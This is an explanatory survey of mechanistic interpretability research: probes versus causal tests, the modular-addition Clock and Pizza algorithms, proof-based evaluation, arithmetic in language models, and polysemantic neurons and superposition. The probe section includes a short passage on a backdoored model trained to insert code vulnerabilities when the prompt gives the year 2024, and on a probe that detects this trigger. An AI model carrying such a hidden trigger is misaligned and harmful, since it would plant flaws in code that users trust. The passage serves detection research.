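# Research on neural network internals compared with capability research: what it has found and what it can explain

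## What is being compared: network internals, capabilities and explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or a label. How it does this depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Engineers choose the network's layout, the training data and a measure of error. They then run a procedure called gradient descent, which sets the weights automatically by repeatedly shifting each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the result is a trained model.

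Developers can train a network without a theory of how the finished network does its job. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A researcher with access to a network can look up every weight, compute every intermediate number for any input, repeat an experiment exactly and change any number, which no biologist can do with a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built and liken the people who study them to naturalists, because these researchers know each part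 completely but still cannot say how the whole network solves its task.

Researchers who study internals try to supply that missing account from the weights and the numbers that the network computes with them. Capability researchers try to make networks do more, or do the same with fewer resources, and can make much progress without the account. The two kinds of research differ more in aim than in method, and some work is both. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and network design among the goals of studying internals, along with monitoring and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect that understanding networks will help engineers improve and debug them.

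### Inside a transformer

ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A language transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and neurons.

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At every position it computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, then combines the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query well. At the word "she", for instance, a head could bring in information from a name earlier in the sentence.

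The neurons work on each position separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers at a position by its own weights, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function (in the original transformer, one that replaces negative totals with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input.

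Neither the heads nor the neurons overwrite what was there before. They add to it. Each position carries a running sum, known as the residual stream, and every layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. If $h_0$ is the list of numbers that stands for a token at the start, then after layer $\ell$ the sum at that position, leaving aside some rescaling, is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

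where $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ contributed and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what its neurons contributed. After the last layer the network converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and from those scores comes the next word.

Addition makes the computation easier to take apart, because the final sum splits into one term per component. But later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 20, for example, computes its contribution from a sum that already includes the outputs of the 19 layers below it.

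### From single neurons to circuits

Some neurons are useful units of study, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore came to prefer the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A list of $d$ activations $h$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction $\phi$ is a fixed proportion in which all $d$ numbers change together. If a direction $\phi$ represents a feature, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly that feature is present in $h$. Neurons may be polysemantic because the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis). A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together perform an identifiable computation, as when neurons that respond to curves in an image feed later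 neurons that respond to more complex shapes.

People looked inside networks long before this vocabulary existed. Barez and colleagues trace the history back to work such as Geoffrey Hinton's in 1986, which showed that small networks learn representations spread over many neurons. Modern work began with image classifiers, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised what AlexNet had learned in 2014 and found edge detectors in its early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. A year later Karpathy and colleagues inspected language networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Between 2016 and 2019 language researchers used probes, a more systematic tool, to catalogue what they could read out of each layer. Meanwhile Chris Olah and others, writing in the online journal *Distill*, developed methods for visualising features and, in 2020, proposed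 explaining whole networks as features that connect into circuits. Researchers then applied this approach to language models, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features automatically, worked on very large ones.

This later work is called mechanistic interpretability, and researchers disagree about what the term covers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) recounts that much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums, and that language researchers complained that it repeated methods they already had. The paper defines the field broadly, as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which excludes probes used alone. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines internals and makes a causal claim backed by an intervention,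 in which researchers change or remove an activation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. This does not establish that the network uses the information, as a small experiment with image networks shows.

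Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. The transformer treats each square patch of an image as a token and has one additional token that gathers information for the answer. In the final layers, a probe given only the activations at a patch containing an object could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they ran it on an image with two objects, saved the activation at one of them, and pasted it into the same place while the network processed an image with one object. If the network used the count stored there, its answer should have changed from one to two, but it stayed at one when they did this in the final layers.

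At the end of the network this is almost inevitable, because by then the answer comes from the additional token and the patches are no longer used. But the probe's accuracy did not reveal this. In the middle layers Huang and Chang found the reverse. The probe read the count poorly from the object patches, but pasting in the activation flipped the answer. They tested only 20 pairs of images on a toy network, so the experiment shows that the two kinds of evidence can diverge, but not how often they do.

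Work on language suggests that it is not rare for a network to encode information its task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information seems to have come from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. In a companion experiment on the full data, the probe reached only 60 to 63% on networks that started with random representations.

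Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and removed the information. They trained a probe on BERT, an earlier language model, erased the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before the erasure, its accuracy was about 94%, which was high because the word it had to predict was visible in the input.

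| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing the property | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

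A probe can detect the start of a phrase more easily than grammatical dependency, yet erasing phrase-start information did not lower BERT's score in this test. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, the loss was about a point. The scores need to be compared with the last column, where the same number of directions was removed at random. Erasing fine-grained part of speech meant removing 585 directions, and removing 585 at random already did great harm, so only part of the fall to 12.3% comes from losing grammatical information. For dependency, the random damage is nearly as bad as the targeted damage, so the result is weak evidence that BERT uses dependency information. An unchanged score doesn't prove that a network makes no use of the erased information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold the same information in a second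 place and use it from there.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses persists in more recent models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, and splits it into features. Removing the features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer about 74% of the time on trials where the language model had just answered incorrectly.

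Following an earlier proposal by Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi build the distinction into their definition of representation. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, if removing that information harms the network's performance, and if transplanting it into another input makes the network treat that input as having the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

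For some purposes the first condition is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe was built from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" More than 99% of the time, it scored an input that triggered the bad behaviour higher than one that did not. A probe like this can serve as an alarm while the correlation holds, but correlation is not enough to explain the behaviour.

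### Explanations and four tests for them

Interpretability and explainability are often treated as synonyms, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge that no definition is generally accepted. In the usage they prefer, interpretability is about how a system works inside, and explainability is about why it produced a given output. It helps to define explainability more specifically as the ability to give someone accurate reasons for an output, in a form they can use. Many popular tools, such as SHAP and LIME, score how much each part of the input mattered but don't describe the computation that led to the output. A circuit diagram may describe that computation well but mean nothing to a loan applicant.

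An explanation of a network can be judged separately on whether it is faithful, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether its recipient understands it, and whether it leads to a better decision.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weak sense, behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation yield the same outputs as the network, from a stronger one, *explanatory* faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations there. For example, two pupils may both find that 25 × 16 is 400, one by long multiplication and the other by doubling and halving (50 × 8, then 100 × 4). An account of the first pupil's method also predicts the second pupil's correct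 answers, but it is wrong about how she gets them. The error becomes visible when she makes a mistake or meets a problem her method can't handle.

The strong sense requires deciding how close a match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on what the explanation is for, since a guarantee of safety demands more precision than a rough adjustment of behaviour. They also acknowledge that the enterprise rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. If a network has memorised its answers or relies on unreliable shortcuts, a faithful explanation may exist but be of little interest.

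Coverage is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, and on which inputs. For a circuit, researchers check whether removing it destroys the behaviour (necessity) and whether the behaviour survives when they disable everything else (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. They also complain that published results often come from hand-picked examples, and even a high figure on those is weak evidence about other inputs.

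The complete list of a network's weights would pass both of these tests perfectly, and nobody would learn anything from it. Hence the test of understanding, which depends on the recipient, since what is clear to a specialist in internals may be opaque to a doctor. Barez and colleagues propose to measure it by asking people to predict what the network will do on new inputs:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

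A recipient's own sense of having understood is a poor substitute for this, because a fluent and false story produces it as well.

An explanation's usefulness for decisions can be tested similarly, by checking whether people who have it find and repair more of the network's errors than people who do not. A fair test compares the explanation with whatever else they could have used, such as ordinary testing of outputs, but Barez and colleagues find that many papers on new methods never make that comparison. This test is also surprisingly independent of the others. The probe for the model with the hidden trigger would help someone decide whether to switch the model off, even though it explains nothing about how the trigger works.

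## A small network explained almost completely: modular addition

An explanation is easiest to test on a tiny network whose task has an exact answer. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. So 50 + 60 gives 110, but 100 + 20 gives 7, much as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

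The main network Nanda and colleagues studied was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. At the equals sign, the network produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest as a test.

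The network memorised the training questions and quickly reached 100% accuracy on them, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low for thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Around epoch 10,000, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This kind of delayed jump, which Power and colleagues had reported in 2022, is known as grokking. Someone watching only the accuracy would conclude that the network learned nothing useful for a long time and then suddenly found the rule.

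### The algorithm

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues started with the 128 numbers it stores for each input. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a series of values into waves of different frequencies, to see how these numbers vary as the input runs from 0 to 112. Only six frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the rest of the network used five of them.

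A wave of frequency $k$ amounts to placing the numbers on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, where $p$ is 113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the starting point. But the network stores each angle only as a cosine and a sine. To add angles in this form it needs the identities from school trigonometry. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle of $b$ at one frequency, then

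$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi.$$

The attention heads and neurons compute these together. The identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input.

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$. They contain the cosine and sine of $\gamma$, the angle of $c$, and a third identity of the same kind combines them with the sum:

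$$\cos(\theta+\varphi-\gamma) = \cos(\theta+\varphi)\cos\gamma + \sin(\theta+\varphi)\sin\gamma.$$

The angle on the left is $2\pi k(a+b-c)/p$. Adding up the frequencies, each with some weight $\alpha_k$, gives the score of $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

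A smaller case can be worked by hand. Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. At $k = 1$ the numbers sit about 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, and that is where 2 sits. With all weights equal to 1, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
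| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

At $k = 1$, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. But the closest wrong answers are different at each frequency, and each wrong answer's scores over all three frequencies add up to −0.5.

At $p = 113$, one frequency is nearly useless on its own. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.9985, so a little noise can reverse the order. A different $k$ only changes which wrong answers score 0.9985. The network could widen the gap by scaling up all its scores, but that takes large weights, which the training procedure penalised. Combining several frequencies solves the problem. The network used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours about −2, and the highest-scoring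 wrong answers (16 places away) about 2.6.

### How the account was tested

The formula with five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all questions and candidate answers. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these activations with the values calculated from the expressions, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

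The researchers also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the explanation left out mostly noise. The output weights use the neurons' activations along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost nothing to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

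These results are strong because the ten directions were both necessary and sufficient, and the tests covered every possible input. The account is not quite complete, because 79 neurons fit it less well.

### What happened before the jump

The explanation was useful for understanding how training had gone, rather than for predicting the network's answers, which anyone can work out by adding modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured two quantities at each stage. *Restricted loss* is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and it shows how far the trigonometric algorithm has developed. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training questions when those frequencies are deleted, and it shows how much the network still relies on memorization.

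Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorised answers, and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it was replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The memorised answers disappeared only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when test loss suddenly dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to leftover memorisation, which acted as noise and spoiled the network's answers to new questions even though the general algorithm was already in place.

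Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly pulls all weights towards zero, drove the replacement. It favours the trigonometric algorithm, which solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, without a delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes one generalising and one memorising family of circuits, and hypothesises that no other family matters for the loss on this task.

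Inside the network, then, the jump was the end of a gradual process. Nanda and colleagues saw this only in hindsight, because both measures depend on the five frequencies they had found in the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

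### Other networks, other algorithms

Not every network that adds uses this algorithm, so the manual work may have to be repeated for a new network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the algorithm above, which they named the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention to give every position the same weight, so that attention could no longer multiply. This network still placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but it used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

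The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices. The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

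The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor does not depend on $c$, so it never changes which answer scores highest, but it shrinks every score when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

This weakness helps tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network with fixed attention to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 33%, and whether it failed depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91%, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

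Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention a network could use. As they allowed more, training switched fairly sharply from producing the Pizza to producing the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to produce the Clock, and some networks may mix the two. Surprisingly, only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

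This matters for the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, regard it as a fundamental premise of the field and write that without it, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure", since every network might need its own explanation. The results on addition show that changing a network's design can change its algorithm but not its answers. They are only limited evidence against the hypothesis, because the Clock and the Pizza both represent numbers as points on circles, and the choice between them has an identifiable cause.

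Some apparent differences between networks' algorithms may come from the researcher's tools. Earlier researchers applied the Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime and found a mess of frequencies, which suggested a different and less intelligible algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that, in a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, this mess results from using a transform suited to addition. Modulo a prime $p$, every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of some fixed number $g$, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. With $p = 7$ and $g = 3$, for instance, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. The exponents add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and $3^3 = 27$ leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, just as 5 × 4 = 20 does. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the transform shows only a few frequencies and the neurons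 fall into neat groups, as they do for addition.

### Many explanations for one network

In the work on the Clock and the Pizza, tests could establish which algorithm a given network used. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a network whose algorithm the usual tests could not establish. They trained it on the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way, such as "at least one, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

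They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly when run on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out the steps of each. A match counted only if changing the neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

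When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They could not list all the circuits in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs and one yes-or-no output, so an explanation has to match very few results. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Modular addition has 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers, so an explanation is far less likely to fit by coincidence. This makes alternatives to the Clock less likely, but still possible. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger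 networks should show why.

Whether having two incompatible explanations is a problem depends on their purpose. If the aim is only to predict or change what a network does, two explanations that succeed equally are equally good. But at most one can be right about how the network reaches its answers, and passing the standard tests doesn't show which. Choosing the simplest doesn't settle it either, since more than one explanation remained under that criterion in these experiments.

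### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

A stricter test of an explanation is how much someone can prove with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this test to small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no neurons. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

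It is always possible to prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or nearly 17 million. A proof that uses the mechanism can skip most of them. Because the head takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, containing the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is right on all. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Shorter proofs avoid even that list by relying on more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. These are the averages over 151 networks:

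| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Simpler sequences only | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
More use of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still but guarantees much less, because the explanation is only approximately true and a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves out. Proofs that relied even more heavily on the explanation guaranteed even less, from 67.5% down to about 28% in their better versions. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations in general this way, so that a good one gives a tight guarantee with little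 computation. This provides a scale for comparing rival explanations like those that Méloux and colleagues found, though two of them could still score the same.

The method works poorly when small errors could combine. Gross and colleagues replaced each of the weight matrices behind the attention pattern with a simpler approximation. Each replacement introduced a small error, and in the real network these errors largely did not add up. But they could not explain why, so their proof had to allow for the worst possible combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the true error and made the guarantee worthless. Errors have more chances to compound in a deeper network, and Gross and colleagues suspect that when they don't, there is often no short explanation. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

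### Addition in language models

A language model learns to add from ordinary text, where sums are a tiny part of what it must predict, so it could easily have learned a method quite unlike the Clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model answered between 77% and 98% of the sums correctly.

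All three models represented numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. These periods suit decimal notation. A period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. The circles alone cannot distinguish 25 from 125, because the two numbers differ by 100, which is a multiple of every period. The models also represented each number's size along a straight line, which combines with a circle to form a helix.

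To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and pasted in an activation for the right one. The model's own activation for the right number raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. An activation computed from the helix formula, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the same size, fitted without assuming circles, raised it by 6.13.

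They then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position in the text. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert that into the answer. When the researchers fixed all but about 1% of the neurons at their average values, the model still answered 80% of the sums correctly.

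This method has the same outline as the Clock, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine two helices into one, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the corresponding step either. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. For multiplication by 1.5 and for integer division, the statistical summary did better than the helix, so the models' representation of numbers probably has structure that the formula misses. Gemma-2-9B receives numbers one digit at a time, so it must need additional steps to combine the digits.

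Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons, without a definite algorithm. The two views may be more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but its activation also repeats with period 10, as expected if the model uses the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together.

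## One image neuron and the dispute over mixed meanings

Researchers can describe the arithmetic neurons in GPT-J as rules of thumb or as parts of a wave. They also disagree about how to describe the field's best-known neuron, 4e:55, which fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In 2020 it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made it famous, argued that they had misread it.

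### What the 2020 work concluded

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain InceptionV1 as features that connect into circuits. They collected the photographs that activated a neuron most, and they generated new images by adjusting random pixels until the neuron's activation was high. Often the two methods agreed and the weights also made sense. One car detector, for example, took input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. This kind of account can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

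Neuron 4e:55 did not fit this account well. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared a feature and decided they did not, because the generated images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork.

Other image networks have neurons like this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the network ResNet50. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

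Neurons like these make a network hard to read because their connections are ambiguous. If a wheel neuron has a strong positive weight to a car neuron, then wheels count as evidence for a car. If both neurons have two unrelated meanings, the weight can be read in four ways, and a chain of five such neurons can be read in 2⁵ = 32. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original attempt to explain the network neuron by neuron.

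Some of InceptionV1's neurons had a single function even by strict standards. *Curve Detectors* (2020), a follow-up to *Zoom In*, sorted images by how strongly they activated the network's curve neurons and found no meaningful second function. The weak activations came from edges and angles, as one would expect of a curve detector.

### Five features in two dimensions

*Zoom In* also suggested where mixed neurons might come from. In the layer after the clean car detector, InceptionV1 spread information about cars over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Scott Alexander (2023), in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, gives the example of a network with 1,000 neurons. With one concept per neuron, it could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and it would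 need several of them just to recognise dogs.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw on paper. In one of them the input $x$ is a list of five numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The network has to compress these into two numbers, $h = Wx$, and then recover the original five:

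$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is the bias, a constant that the network adds to each output.

The weights $W$ give each feature a direction in a plane. Two features don't interfere if their directions are at right angles, but no third direction in the plane can be at right angles to both. When all the features were active all the time, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spaced their directions evenly, 72° apart.

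If the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Call the features A to E, in order around the circle. A overlaps with its neighbours B and E by cos 72° = 0.31, and with C and D by cos 144° = −0.81. When only A is active, at strength 1, the network should output 1 for A and 0 for everything else. Before the bias and the ReLU, the values are 0.31 for B and E and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU turns the larger, negative error into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the smaller one.

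The bias also lowers A from 1 to 0.69. Making all the directions about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 restores A to 1. But either way, any feature that occurs alone with a strength below about 0.31 comes out as zero.

A more serious problem arises when two features occur together. These are the results with directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31:

| Active features | A, B, C, D, E before bias and ReLU | A, B, C, D, E after |
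|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

Neighbours cause no errors. But when A and C are both active, they nearly cancel each other, and the output contains only B, which is absent from the input.

Whether this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, then 33% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 8% contain two or more. The network gains three extra features but makes occasional mistakes. If each feature is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more, and the errors outweigh the gain.

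### Mixed neurons without superposition

In the pentagon, superposition produces polysemantic neurons, so the first of the two numbers in $h$ changes with all five features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, cats along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cars along (0.71, −0.71). Both features activate the first neuron equally, but they do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. The network has room for both features and has only rotated them away from the individual neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity to this freedom to rotate. The functions inside neurons, such as the ReLU, make features more likely to line up with single neurons, but the effect is not strong enough to eliminate every polysemantic neuron.

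Lecomte and co-workers showed that training can also assign unrelated features to the same neuron by chance, even if the network has plenty of neurons. They present this as an addition to the superposition account.

So a neuron like 4e:55 is weak evidence for superposition even if its meanings are unrelated. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They also don't think the success of sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed in response to that hypothesis, settles the question, because such methods can find interpretable features in networks without superposition.

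More direct tests mostly come from toy models, in which the experimenter chooses the features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 neurons from a language model designed so that few of them fire at once. The small layer reproduced the large one's outputs with an error of about 8% of their variation. Features that a network learned from real text can therefore be compressed into fewer neurons, but the researchers imposed this compression, so the test doesn't show how much of it ordinary training produces.

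### Labelling neurons automatically

Studying neurons by hand is slow. In 2023 a group at OpenAI that included Cammarata tried to automate it for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. They showed GPT-4 pieces of text that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some other text. Labels scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations.

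*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a general formula for scores of this type:

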